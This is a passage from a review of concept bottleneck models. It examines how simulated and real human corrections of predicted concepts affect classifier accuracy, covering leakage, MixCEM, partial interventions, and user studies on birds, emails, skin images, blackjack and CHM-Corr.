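Corrections from a real radiologist may help less, for two reasons. First, radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade, so supplying a concept comes close to supplying part of the answer. Second, the dataset has no separate assessment of eight of the ten concepts for patients who never had a grade of 2 or more in either knee (on the original 0 to 4 scale). The researchers set those values to zero, so some of the "true" zeros are based on the patient's grades rather than on anyone looking for the feature.

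In the bird simulation, the researchers corrected related concepts together, one group at a time in random order. For instance, they set all the wing-colour concepts at once, as if a person had answered a question about wing colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. Shin and colleagues, who corrected single concepts at random, had to correct 43 of the 112 concepts to halve the error. Correcting all 112 reduced it to zero.

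### What the recorded bird concepts give away

An error of zero is suspiciously low for photographs in which birds face away from the camera or sit behind branches. It comes largely from how researchers prepare the concept labels.

The original CUB-200 labels describe individual photographs. Each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and the workers often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues removed this noise by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. They then kept the 112 concepts that were present in at least ten species.

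After this step, every photograph of a species has the same list of concept values, so the list works as a code for the species. Eight well-chosen yes-or-no values are enough to tell 200 species apart, since they allow 256 combinations, and this list has 112 values. An oracle that fills in the whole list in effect gives f the species, and filling in some of the values gives f part of the code. A person who did not already know the species could not look those values up and would have to judge them from the photograph.

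A person who corrects concepts accurately can do worse than the oracle. Shin and colleagues give the example of the Black Tern, which has black underparts in most of the dataset's photographs and white ones in a few. Majority voting labels the underparts black in all of them. For a white-bellied tern, the oracle therefore enters "black", which pushes f towards the right species, while a person who enters "white" may push f towards a wrong one.

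Species-level labels can also describe parts that the photograph does not show. In a picture of an Eastern Bluebird taken from behind, the label would still list a rusty throat. Koh and colleagues anticipated this and used the dataset's notes on which parts are visible. They inserted a recorded value only if the concept was visible (main text) and set every other concept to 0, the same value as "absent" (appendix). Their oracle therefore marked hidden features as absent even when the species label listed them.

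Shin and colleagues tested that rule on photographs for which g had predicted every concept correctly, so a harmless correction should have changed nothing. The error kept rising as they corrected more concepts and ended at more than seven times its starting value. A Black Tern's wings still have a colour when they are out of view, but setting "black wings" to 0 gives f the same input as wings that are not black. Simulations could avoid both problems by keeping g's estimate for hidden parts.

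An interface for real users has a similar problem. Knab and colleagues point out that a zero can mean that the evidence is weak, that the concept is definitely absent or that nobody knows. A user who can only switch a concept on or off cannot record that they can't see it.

Correction works less well on other datasets. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concept labels from medical experts, Shin and colleagues still had an error of about 29% after correcting every concept. They looked for reasons using artificial data they could control. Full correction brought the error to zero when the concept list contained everything that determined the label, but left an error of about 13% when they hid half of the concepts. The final error also rose when members of the same class could differ in their concepts, a variation that majority voting removes from the bird data.

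Koh and colleagues called their bird results "optimistic" because the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same values. The results show that f can make good use of accurate concept values, but they give little evidence of how much a person looking at the photograph would help.

### Leakage

In some models, corrections fail because the concept values hold information unrelated to the concept, a problem called leakage. Suppose a jointly trained model gives "rusty throat" a value of 0.9 for Eastern Bluebirds and 0.7 for Barn Swallows, which also have rusty throats. A user would read both values as "present", but f can use the difference to tell the two species apart. If the user confirms that a swallow's throat is rusty by setting the value to 1, that difference is lost, and f may change its prediction from swallow to bluebird.

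Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the definition using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the label if

I(model's value for the concept; label) > I(recorded value of the concept; label)

A concept's value can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the value for "rusty throat" might partly encode wing colour, so a user who corrected the throat would also alter the information f receives about the wings.

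Leakage helps explain the differences between training methods. An independently trained f learns from recorded values that are either 0 or 1, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. Joint training rewards g and f for using that difference. Shin and colleagues found that corrections on SkinCon increased the error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts were corrected first. They suggest leakage and a concept list that was too short as possible causes.

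One defence is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Shin and colleagues found that rounding raises the initial error, but the gap closes quickly as a user corrects the most uncertain concepts. Another defence changes the training. Ordinary training checks that the concept can be predicted from the model's internal representation of it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes also checking that the representation can be predicted from the concept, which is hard if the representation contains anything extra.

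It is hard to tell how well such defences work because researchers measure leakage in different ways. Knab and colleagues found no standard procedure for measuring it as of May 2026. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a benchmark that scores models on leakage and four other properties, including whether a concept value depends on the right part of the image.

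### Corrections on degraded images

Many newer models are designed to leak because their concept lists are incomplete. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of an incomplete list by keeping only a quarter of the CUB-200 concepts. The accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck model fell from 71.0% to 56.5%. A concept embedding model, which gives f a long list of numbers for each concept instead of a single value, fell only from 76.7% to 74.4%. The extra numbers come from the image and can carry information that the remaining concepts lack.

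In a concept embedding model, g computes two such lists for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction determines which of the two f receives. Because g computed both lists from the image, information from the image still reaches f after the correction. The correction therefore doesn't erase a useful hint, as it did with the swallow. But if the image is unlike those in training, the remaining information may be misleading, and the user cannot remove it. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

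In one experiment, researchers added random black and white specks to test images and then inserted oracle corrections. Even with every concept corrected, the concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on the speckled images than on clean ones. The plain model was equally accurate on both, because a full correction replaces everything the label predictor f receives with fixed values, so the specks' effect on the concept predictor g can't change the prediction.

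This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to combine human and machine judgement, because a person can help most when images are degraded. Without corrections, the concept embedding model identified only 24.1% of the birds in the reduced-concept test when specks covered 5% of the pixels. An expert can often still see a striped chest or a bone spur through such noise.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a model called MixCEM to keep the benefit of leakage on clean images and block it on strange ones. It represents each concept as a fixed part, which is the same for all images, plus a part computed from the image:

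representation = fixed part + (1 − H) × image part

H is the model's uncertainty about the concept, from 0 to 1. Noise tends to make g uncertain, which raises H and shrinks the image part, so correcting a concept has nearly the same effect as in the plain model. On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model (74.5% with the reduced bird list). On noisy images, it responded much better to corrections, improving on the concept embedding model by up to about 48% on a set of animal photographs.

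MixCEM did not always recover its clean-image accuracy when concepts were missing from the list. It also cannot help when the noise is too heavy for even the expert to identify the concept. Its accuracy before any correction was only 29.7% in the test with 5% specks, so most of its advantage depends on someone supplying accurate concepts.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga later argued that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, since labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every feature that will matter. A model restricted to the listed concepts can therefore lose accuracy, and few people will accept a large loss in return for a cleaner explanation. On this view, leakage is harmless, or "benign", if it supplies the missing information and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction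 changes.

The main experiment used only 22 bird concepts. A strict, independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, in which f also received 500 unlabelled values computed from the image, identified 73.3%. Corrections normally have no effect on hybrid models of this size when concepts are missing. They worked well on this one because its training also penalised label errors made after the system had replaced all 22 concepts with their recorded values, which trained f on corrected lists.

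Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the hybrid model used the concepts in the same way as the strict one, by comparing their five largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without the penalty shared 2.01 with the strict one. This is good evidence that the penalty makes f use the concepts, but it doesn't show how much of a prediction they explain, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

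Critics of leakage object that users can no longer tell from the concept list how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list cannot fully explain the label either, and is less accurate. That reply is reasonable for users who only want to read the explanation, but those who want to edit it cannot correct the 500 unlabelled values, which have no names. If those values caused the mistake, accurate concepts may not be enough to fix it.

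### Correcting some concepts and not others

The penalty that makes hybrid models responsive covers only the case where every concept is correct, but users will check just a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored the paper, so it partly tests his own proposal.

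They began with a proof that a true correction can do any amount of damage even when a model comes as close as one likes to meeting the two conditions for benign leakage. Their construction works like the cancelling errors above, except that one of the errors sits in a value the user can't edit. Take one listed concept and one unlisted fact, each either 0 or 1, and let the correct answer be

answer = concept + 3 × unlisted fact

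The model stores whether the unlisted fact matches its own prediction of the concept, rather than the fact itself. Suppose the concept is really 1 and the unlisted fact is 0, so the correct answer is 1. The model wrongly predicts 0 for the concept and stores "same". From these, f recovers 0 for the unlisted fact and outputs 0, which is off by 1. The user then corrects the concept to 1. The stored value is still "same", so f now uses 1 for the unlisted fact as well and outputs 4, which is off by 3. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a larger number increases this error without limit.

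The proof shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common, so the experiments are more informative about practice. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because the result depends on how f uses the information.

Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB-200 and trained hybrid models on each. They then inserted the recorded concept values one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average loss, a measure of error that takes the model's confidence into account. They counted an order as harmful if the loss at any point was higher than with no corrections.

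| Training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Worst average increase along the way | Harmful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors after full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Same, plus a penalty for each harmful step | Not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198. The first penalty fixed that, but in nearly every correction order, some stretch of corrections was still harmful. The second penalty, which the researchers introduced, applies during training whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. It reduced the worst increase by about 93%, while the accuracy of uncorrected predictions went from 78.2% to 78.1%. Corrections were also harmful more often when the chosen concepts explained less of the label.

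The 91.2% is less bad than it sounds, because an order counts as harmful however small the increase, and the increases were small. They are also averages over all the test photographs, so they can't be used to tell how often a correction turned a right label into a wrong one. The −0.0019 may be more discouraging, because it means that even with the first penalty, 50 true corrections barely improved the average prediction.

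That is far from the zero error Shin and colleagues reached on the same photographs, and the concept labels may partly explain the difference. Verghese and colleagues describe theirs as labels of individual images rather than species. Such labels include crowdworkers' mistakes and can vary between birds of the same species. They are also closer to what a real user would give a system.

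## Do people decide more accurately when they can correct concepts?

So far, people who can correct a model's concepts have not decided significantly more accurately than people who can only read them. The best evidence comes from two experiments by Bogani and colleagues, with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions in total. The experiments compared people who could edit concepts with people who had static concepts, only a label, or no help.

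### The email and sparrow experiments

In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people looked at photographs of birds and decided whether each showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Bogani and colleagues recruited them online in the UK and divided them, mostly at random, into four groups:

- People with no support saw only the email or photograph.
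- People with label-only support also saw the model's prediction.
- People with static concepts saw the prediction and six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for the others.
- People with editable concepts could also click a box to switch it, and the prediction updated.

Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of the ten. Participants did not find out whether their answers were right, but the five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus.

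In each task, three of the six concepts suggested one answer and three suggested the other. A problem alert, time pressure and a request to open an attachment suggested that an email was fraudulent. An update notification, an operational tone and a request for a reply suggested that it was legitimate. A yellow-to-orange eyebrow, a yellow-to-orange chest and plain sides suggested a Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, white throat and striped chest suggested a Savannah sparrow.

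The researchers removed the senders' addresses and replaced names with placeholders so that people could not spot fraud from clues the model lacked. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the concepts, but it also removes information that people checking a real inbox could have combined with the model's.

### Accuracy in the four groups

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
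| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Static concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone | 80% | 80% |

In the email experiment, people were significantly more accurate with any of the three kinds of support than with none. In the sparrow experiment, both kinds of concepts significantly improved accuracy over no support, but the label alone did not. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three supported groups in either experiment.

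People were no more accurate with editable concepts than with static ones when classifying emails, and one percentage point more accurate when classifying sparrows. A modest effect is still possible. The 95% intervals for the difference, calculated from the reported odds ratios, are about −6 to +3 points for emails and −6 to +6 for sparrows.

The gap between label-only support and concepts is harder to interpret, because the concept groups got extra guidance as well as coloured boxes. Their instructions described the six features and which answer each one suggested, and for the sparrows they also got pictures of the relevant body parts. The label-only group had only the three example photographs of each species that everyone saw. Some of the concept groups' advantage may therefore come from having learned how to tell the birds apart. This doesn't affect the comparison between static and editable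 concepts, since both groups got the same guidance.

Two supported groups did differ significantly on the emails that the model got wrong. People with static concepts were right 68% of the time, and people with only the label 55%. People with editable concepts did slightly worse than people with static ones on those emails and slightly better on the sparrows that the model got wrong, but neither difference was close to significant.

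### What the headline claim rests on

The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that concept bottleneck models, "and particularly their interactive component", can improve team accuracy beyond what people achieve alone or with only a label. The main comparison does not support the claim about interaction. In the sparrow experiment, the editable group's 83% was not significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.64). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

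The claim depends on a further analysis that leaves out the 30 of 86 people (35%) who could edit concepts but never did. The remaining 56 were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the label-only group, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049). Even this selected group was not significantly more accurate than people with static concepts (p = 0.71).

The exclusion makes the comparison unfair because it removes people from only one group. Some people in the other groups would also have ignored the boxes if they had been able to click them, but they stay in because nobody can identify them. The reported averages imply that the 30 excluded people were right about 77% of the time. If they were less interested in the task, leaving them out would raise the group's average even if editing had no effect on accuracy.

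Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who edited may have been more motivated, but argue that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the email experiment, excluding the 31 of 87 people who never edited brought no comparable improvement.

That reply addresses only part of the concern. Their supplementary tables show that the exclusion helped the editable group in both experiments, raising its odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those with no support for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows. The increase for emails was smaller, and the group's lead over label-only support was still not statistically significant. Motivation may also matter more for sparrows. The researchers excluded 38% of recruits from that experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% for emails, and they suggest that unfamiliar birds may have held people's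 attention less well.

The effect on people who edited can also be estimated without excluding anyone. If clickable boxes make no difference to people who never click them, the one-point gap between the editable and static groups comes entirely from the 65% who did, so editing raised their accuracy by about 1.5 points (1 / 0.65). For emails, the same calculation gives zero. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are much smaller than the seven-point gap behind the headline claim, which also includes the effects of the static concepts, the lesson and the selection of keener people.

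Better evidence for editing comes from the sparrow experiment, where people were right on 88% of the photographs for which they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. The analysis accounted for some people being more accurate and some photographs being easier. The difference was still significant after excluding people who never edited, so general motivation cannot easily explain it.

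But people chose which photographs to edit. Someone who clearly sees a striped chest that the model missed is likely to click the box and to know the species anyway. Randomly varying which photographs people can edit would test whether editing itself improves accuracy. With emails, people were about equally accurate whether they had edited (82%) or not (83%).

The attention checks also removed people unevenly. Of the 196 people who failed them in the sparrow experiment, 130 had no support, 38 had only the label, 19 had static concepts and 9 had editable ones. The researchers then assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups to even out the numbers. Their results were the same when they used only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned at random. If the checks removed less careful people, they removed more of them from the label-only group than from the editable group, which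 would make editing look worse by comparison.

### What people changed

People made an average of 6.9 changes over ten emails and 9.6 over ten photographs. They targeted the model's errors reasonably well. In the email experiment, they changed 22% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. In the sparrow experiment, the figures were 33% and 5%.

They still left most of the model's concept errors in place, partly because about a third of participants never edited. Those who did edit changed roughly 34% of the wrong concepts for emails and 51% for sparrows.

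The 9% is a bigger problem than it looks because a model usually gets most of its concepts right. People changed more right values than wrong ones unless more than 29% of the email concepts shown were wrong, and the model got only about 10% wrong on a test set of 1,000 emails. But not all changes to right values were mistakes. The instructions invited people to try different settings to see how the prediction changed, and some email concepts are open to interpretation. When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the sparrow concepts.

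The wording of the sparrow concepts created another problem. Bogani and colleagues renamed some of them to make them easier to understand, but two of the new names describe different features from the ones the model had learned. People saw "crested head" where the model had learned "brown crown", and eyebrow colour where it had learned nape colour. A person could therefore judge the displayed feature accurately and still give the model the wrong value for the learned one.

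### How much a correction could achieve

Corrections may have had more effect on sparrows than on emails because of the models rather than the people. The email model was right on 92.3% of test emails when it used its own concept predictions and 93% when it used the recorded concepts, so even perfect corrections would have raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. On the 59 sparrow test photographs, replacing the model's predictions with the recorded concepts raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%.

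The 100% follows from how the researchers set up the task. They picked six concepts that all have opposite species-level values in CUB-200 for the two sparrows. They also used only photographs that showed all the relevant parts of the bird, and checked the concepts by hand, to avoid asking people about features they could not see. These controls are sensible for an experiment, but they make correction easier than it would be with ordinary photographs.

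The interface also made each correction large. The model stored each concept as a number from −1 (absent) to 1 (present), and a click replaced that number with the full value of the opposite sign. If the model had given "striped chest" −0.5, a weak prediction that it was absent, one click changed it to 1. People could not strengthen a weak prediction they agreed with, because a second click only restored the original number.

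### Did the teams beat the model?

On average, people with editable concepts were more accurate than both the model and people working alone, which is what complementarity requires. People with static concepts also outperformed both, so complementarity did not depend on editing. Bogani and colleagues do not report a significance test for the teams' lead of two or three points over the model.

The choice of emails also makes the team look better, compared with the model alone, than it would in ordinary use. The model's test accuracy was 92.3%, but the researchers chose emails so that it would be right only 80% of the time. People with static concepts accepted about 87% of its right predictions and rejected 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, if the model had its usual accuracy, they would be right about 85% of the time, about seven points below the model alone.

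The sparrow result is more likely to carry over, since 80% is close to that model's test accuracy of 81.4%. People with editable concepts accepted 89% of right predictions and rejected 60% of wrong ones. By the break-even rule, they would beat any model that is right less than 84.5% of the time, a limit only about three points above this model's accuracy.

Even so, the model's mistakes seem to have misled people. Judging by the group averages, people with no support were right on roughly 70% of the sparrows that the model mislabelled, compared with 60% for people with editable concepts, though this difference was not significant.

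The teams also benefited from having only two possible answers, because anyone who rejected a wrong label automatically chose the right one. Bogani and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that a task with more classes would typically need more concepts for people to check.

### Clinicians and blackjack players

In an earlier paper, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images each. Every image showed either a malignant melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could adjust each one with a slider. Half of the clinicians also had saliency maps, which highlight the areas of an image that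 influenced the model.

Seven of the clinicians made 93 corrections, and two of them made almost 60 of these. The seven were right on 78.6% of images (55 of 70) and the other five on 78.0% (39 of 50), a difference of less than one diagnosis. Both figures are higher than the model's 70% on the same images. But the clinicians never diagnosed without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped them.

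In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The concepts described the cards, including the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers scored a move as right if it matched a standard strategy guide, regardless of who won the game, so players who sensibly followed a different strategy were scored as less accurate.

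Half of the players used a model that suggested moves with 98.9% accuracy, and half used one with 81.3% accuracy. The researchers made the second model less accurate on the standard deck by training it on a deck with differently styled aces and sevens. (Their discussion of trust gives the accuracies as 99.8% and 96.4%, but these are the models' scores for concepts, not moves.) For each model, they formed four groups of 13 people. One group saw only the suggested move, one had static concepts, one had editable concepts, and one had editable concepts with saliency maps.

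| Support | Accurate model (98.9%) | Weaker model (81.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Static concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, made no corrections | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, made corrections | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, made no corrections | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable concepts and saliency maps, made corrections | 83.4% | 86.6% |

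Correction looks most useful with the weaker model and no saliency maps, where people who made corrections were right on 84.3% of moves and people who did not were right on 75.7%. As in the sparrow experiment, this compares people who chose to make corrections with people who chose not to. Both figures come from a single group of 13. At least nine of the 13 would have to have made corrections for the group as a whole to have beaten the static group's 81.4%. Across all four groups that could make corrections, 23 of 52 people did.

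With the accurate model, players who could edit concepts averaged below the static group's 91.0%, whether or not they made corrections. They would all have done better by accepting every suggestion.

Across the whole study, Furby and colleagues found that people who made corrections were not significantly more accurate than people who could have made them but did not (p = 0.195). Showing concepts significantly improved accuracy over showing only the suggested move (p = 0.042), but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and reaches significance more easily.

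### Better concepts without better decisions

In the skin study and with the weaker blackjack model, people's corrections usually made the concept lists more accurate and never made them less accurate. The exception was the accurate blackjack model, whose concepts left little to improve.

Corrections improved the models' concepts but mostly did not improve their predictions. In the skin study, the model was about as accurate after one to three corrections as before. The accurate blackjack model got slightly worse at first and then much worse, and only the weaker one tended to improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models relied on different concepts from the ones people thought important. In the skin study, for example, only 14 of the 93 corrections changed the predicted diagnosis.

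The incomplete corrections described in the previous section could have the same effect, and they are especially likely in blackjack. Changing the dealer's card from a ten to a seven means switching one concept off and another on, and after only the first step, the list shows the dealer with either no card or two.

Many of the changes were exploratory rather than attempts to correct errors. Furby and colleagues counted a change as an error correction if the person moved a slider once and left it near one end, and counted all others, including repeated changes and intermediate values, as exploration. By that measure, 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack were exploratory, as were 73 of the 84 made with the accurate model. Accuracy partway through a series of exploratory changes does not show what the model would do with a user's considered corrections.

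Bogani and colleagues criticise several parts of this design. The groups were small, and blackjack is not a typical use for a concept bottleneck model. The sliders let people set a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten, to a value like 0.6, which has no clear meaning. Neither study had a group that worked without the model throughout. The clinician study also had no comparison group that saw only a label or static concepts, so the effect of correction cannot be separated from the effect of having the model.

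These criticisms are fair, though the blackjack players did each play one game without the model and got 74.4% of moves right. That game always came first, so practice could explain some of their later improvement.

### Editing a recommender's concepts

Furby and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which people improved their recommendations by 20 to 47% by editing concepts. The study is *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023). Its system reads a set of papers that interest a researcher, describes their interests as a list of phrases and uses the phrases to recommend more papers. The researcher can add, remove or rename phrases, or mark the ones to focus on or avoid.

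Twenty computer-science researchers tried this system and a simpler one without phrases, in which they could only exclude some of the original papers. The table shows how highly each system ranked the papers people saved, on a scale where 100 is best.

| Measure | Editable phrases, before and after | Excluding papers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first saved paper | 70.8 → 90.0 | 67.0 → 85.4 |
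| Ranking of the top 5 | 50.9 → 74.8 | 48.3 → 67.5 |
| Ranking of the top 20 | 71.7 → 86.2 | 69.2 → 82.0 |

The 20 to 47% improvement is in the middle column. The simpler system improved by 18 to 40%, which was not significantly different. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the system any feedback at all, rather than from editing a readable explanation.

The figure also does not measure the correction of mistaken concepts, because people had already cleaned up their list of phrases before they saw the "before" recommendations. On average, they had deleted about five phrases and added one. The later gains came mainly from choosing which of the remaining phrases to focus on or avoid.

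Recommendation is also an easier problem than classification, because a recommendation counted as good if the person saved it. Success at steering recommendations is therefore weak evidence about team accuracy.

### Medical systems still awaiting tests with clinicians

Researchers most often propose concept correction for medicine, but only the skin study, with 12 clinicians, appears to have measured clinicians' accuracy while they corrected concepts. Other recent papers describe tools or simulate the clinician.

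*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer. The prototype lists seven features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks, and suggests a set of possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. When the user corrects a feature, the set changes, and melanoma may appear in it. The interface also marks which features the user has confirmed and which come only from the model. The researchers hope that people will rely on the model less blindly if they don't have to accept or reject a single answer. They plan to test the prototype with dermatologists.

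*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that lets a doctor reject a concept, which sets its contribution to zero, or mark an area of the image for the model to prioritise or ignore. If the model associates an area with the wrong concept, prioritising that area makes the error worse.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports that oracle corrections of wrong concepts improved AUC in cancer imaging. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. It rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The simulation changed only the wrong concepts, but a radiologist would first have to find them. The paper lists this as a limitation and recommends tests in which radiologists choose what to review.

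### When might correction help?

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concept models help most when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are clear and when they use the controls. Their two experiments cannot separate these conditions, but the blackjack and skin studies add some evidence.

| Task | Model accuracy in the study | Static concepts | Editable concepts | People who edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
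| Emails | 80% | 83% | 83% | 56 of 87 |
| Sparrows | 80% | 82% | 83% | 56 of 86 |
| Skin images | 70% | Not tested | 78.3% | 7 of 12 |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 98.9% | 91.0% | 83.4% to 86.6% | 23 of 52 with both models |
| Blackjack, weaker model | 81.3% | 81.4% | 75.7% to 86.6% | 23 of 52 with both models |

The evidence on difficulty mostly concerns how hard the task felt. People without support scored almost the same on emails (76%) as on sparrows (73%), but they were more confident about emails. Across all groups, people gave the highest confidence rating for 25% of emails and 12% of sparrows. Someone who feels sure of the answer has little reason to check six boxes. But the sparrow experiment also had clearer concepts and a model that corrections could improve much more, and any of these differences could explain its slightly better results.

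Clear concepts are not enough to make corrections useful. The value of a playing card is a very clear concept, yet players gained nothing from correcting the accurate blackjack model. The model was wrong about only one move in 90, so almost any change was more likely to do harm than good.

Only the blackjack study varied the model's accuracy while keeping the task the same. Its results fit the idea that corrections help more when the model makes more mistakes, but the groups were too small to establish it. For corrections to help, people also have to notice the mistakes, which is easy when the model misreads an ace but not when it misjudges "operational tone".

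About 65% of people edited in each task, so willingness to edit does not explain the difference between emails and sparrows. It does limit what an editable explanation can achieve, because about a third of people never clicked a box. Bogani and colleagues had explicitly asked them to adjust the concepts to match their own view, even when they agreed with the model's label.

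## Do people decide more accurately when they can choose the image region?

In the most direct test so far, choosing the image region made almost no difference to accuracy. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a bird classifier's predictions were correct. People who could choose which parts of the photograph the classifier used were right 73.57% of the time, compared with 72.68% for those who could only see which parts it had used (p = 0.749). But the study was small, and it didn't measure whether people's edits led to better labels.

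### How CHM-Corr identifies a bird

The classifier in that study, CHM-Corr, comes from Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. It compares small areas of a new photograph with matching areas of photographs whose species it already knows:

1. A neural network computes an embedding of the whole photograph, and CHM-Corr retrieves the 50 training photographs with the most similar embeddings.
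2. CHM-Corr divides the new photograph into a seven-by-seven grid. For each of the 49 squares, a second network finds the corresponding area in each retrieved photograph, ideally matching beak to beak and wing to wing.
3. CHM-Corr keeps the squares that most resemble the retrieved photograph as a whole.
4. It measures how similar each of these squares is to its match, and adds up the five highest values.
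5. It ranks the 50 photographs by their totals. The most common species among the top 20 becomes the label.

If q₁ to q₅ are the embeddings of the five best-matching squares and g₁ to g₅ are the embeddings of their matches, then

total = cos(q₁, g₁) + cos(q₂, g₂) + … + cos(q₅, g₅)

Here cos is cosine similarity, a version of the dot product that compares the pattern of the numbers in two lists, regardless of their overall size.

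The static explanation shows up to five training photographs of the predicted species and marks the five pairs of matching squares on each. In the editable version, CHM-Corr++, the user replaces step 3 by choosing the squares. In one example from the 2024 study, CHM-Corr used only squares on a cardinal's body and labelled the bird a Summer Tanager, which is also red. When the user added the beak, the label changed to Cardinal.

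The user's choice does not affect step 1, so it cannot bring in a species missing from the 50 retrieved photographs. A species with only a few photographs among the 50 is also at a disadvantage. If three of them show cardinals, the right squares could move all three to the top of the ranking, but cardinals would still lose to any species with four photographs in the top 20. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Chipping Sparrow that CHM-Corr first labelled a Baird's Sparrow. As the user tried different squares, the label changed to three other sparrows but never to Chipping Sparrow.

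### What the static explanation achieved

In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested the static explanation on members of the public. For the bird task, they recruited 355 people online and divided them among six kinds of support, with about 60 people assigned to each. Each person answered yes or no to whether the classifier's label was right for 30 predictions, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the label, the classifier's confidence and six example photographs of the predicted species.

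People who saw CHM-Corr's explanations were right 69.72% of the time, compared with 65.72% for a group that saw the same predictions and training photographs without the marked squares. The difference is significant, so marking the squares seems to have improved accuracy by four percentage points. People who saw only a label and a confidence score were right 65.50% of the time, but this comparison is weaker because their labels came from a different classifier, so they also judged different photographs and different mistakes.

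The benefit did not extend to everyday objects. The researchers ran the same experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, most of which are more familiar than bird species. People scored 77.23% with the marked squares and 77.56% without them. People who saw only a label and a confidence score did best, at 81.56%, but they again worked with a different classifier.

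The paper also reports complementarity, which came from dividing the photographs between the classifier and people rather than having people check every label. The system automatically accepted CHM-Corr's label when the classifier was confident and sent the remaining photographs to people. On birds, this raised accuracy from 85.48% for CHM-Corr alone to 86.25% for the team. Averaged over the study's four classifiers, the gain was 0.02 percentage points for birds and 2.11 for ImageNet.

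This is weaker than complementarity as defined earlier, for two reasons. The paper's "human-only" accuracy comes from people who saw the model's label, so the study has no figure for people working alone. People also only accepted or rejected labels, so the team was scored as correct for rejecting a wrong species even though nobody named the right one.

### Letting people choose the squares

For the 2024 study, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning. They completed 70 batches of 20 decisions, 28 with the static explanation and 42 with the editable one. About half of the classifier's predictions were wrong. On average, people using the editable version tried new squares 1.93 times per photograph, so they saw about three predictions before deciding.

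| | Static explanation | Editable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Model originally right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Model originally wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| Number of decisions | 560 | 840 |

When people could edit the explanation, they accepted slightly more of the classifier's correct predictions and rejected slightly fewer of its wrong ones. They accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions with or without editing.

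The results varied more with what happened after people chose new squares:

| Original label | Effect of the edit | Accuracy of people's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Label stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right | Label became wrong | 75.21% |
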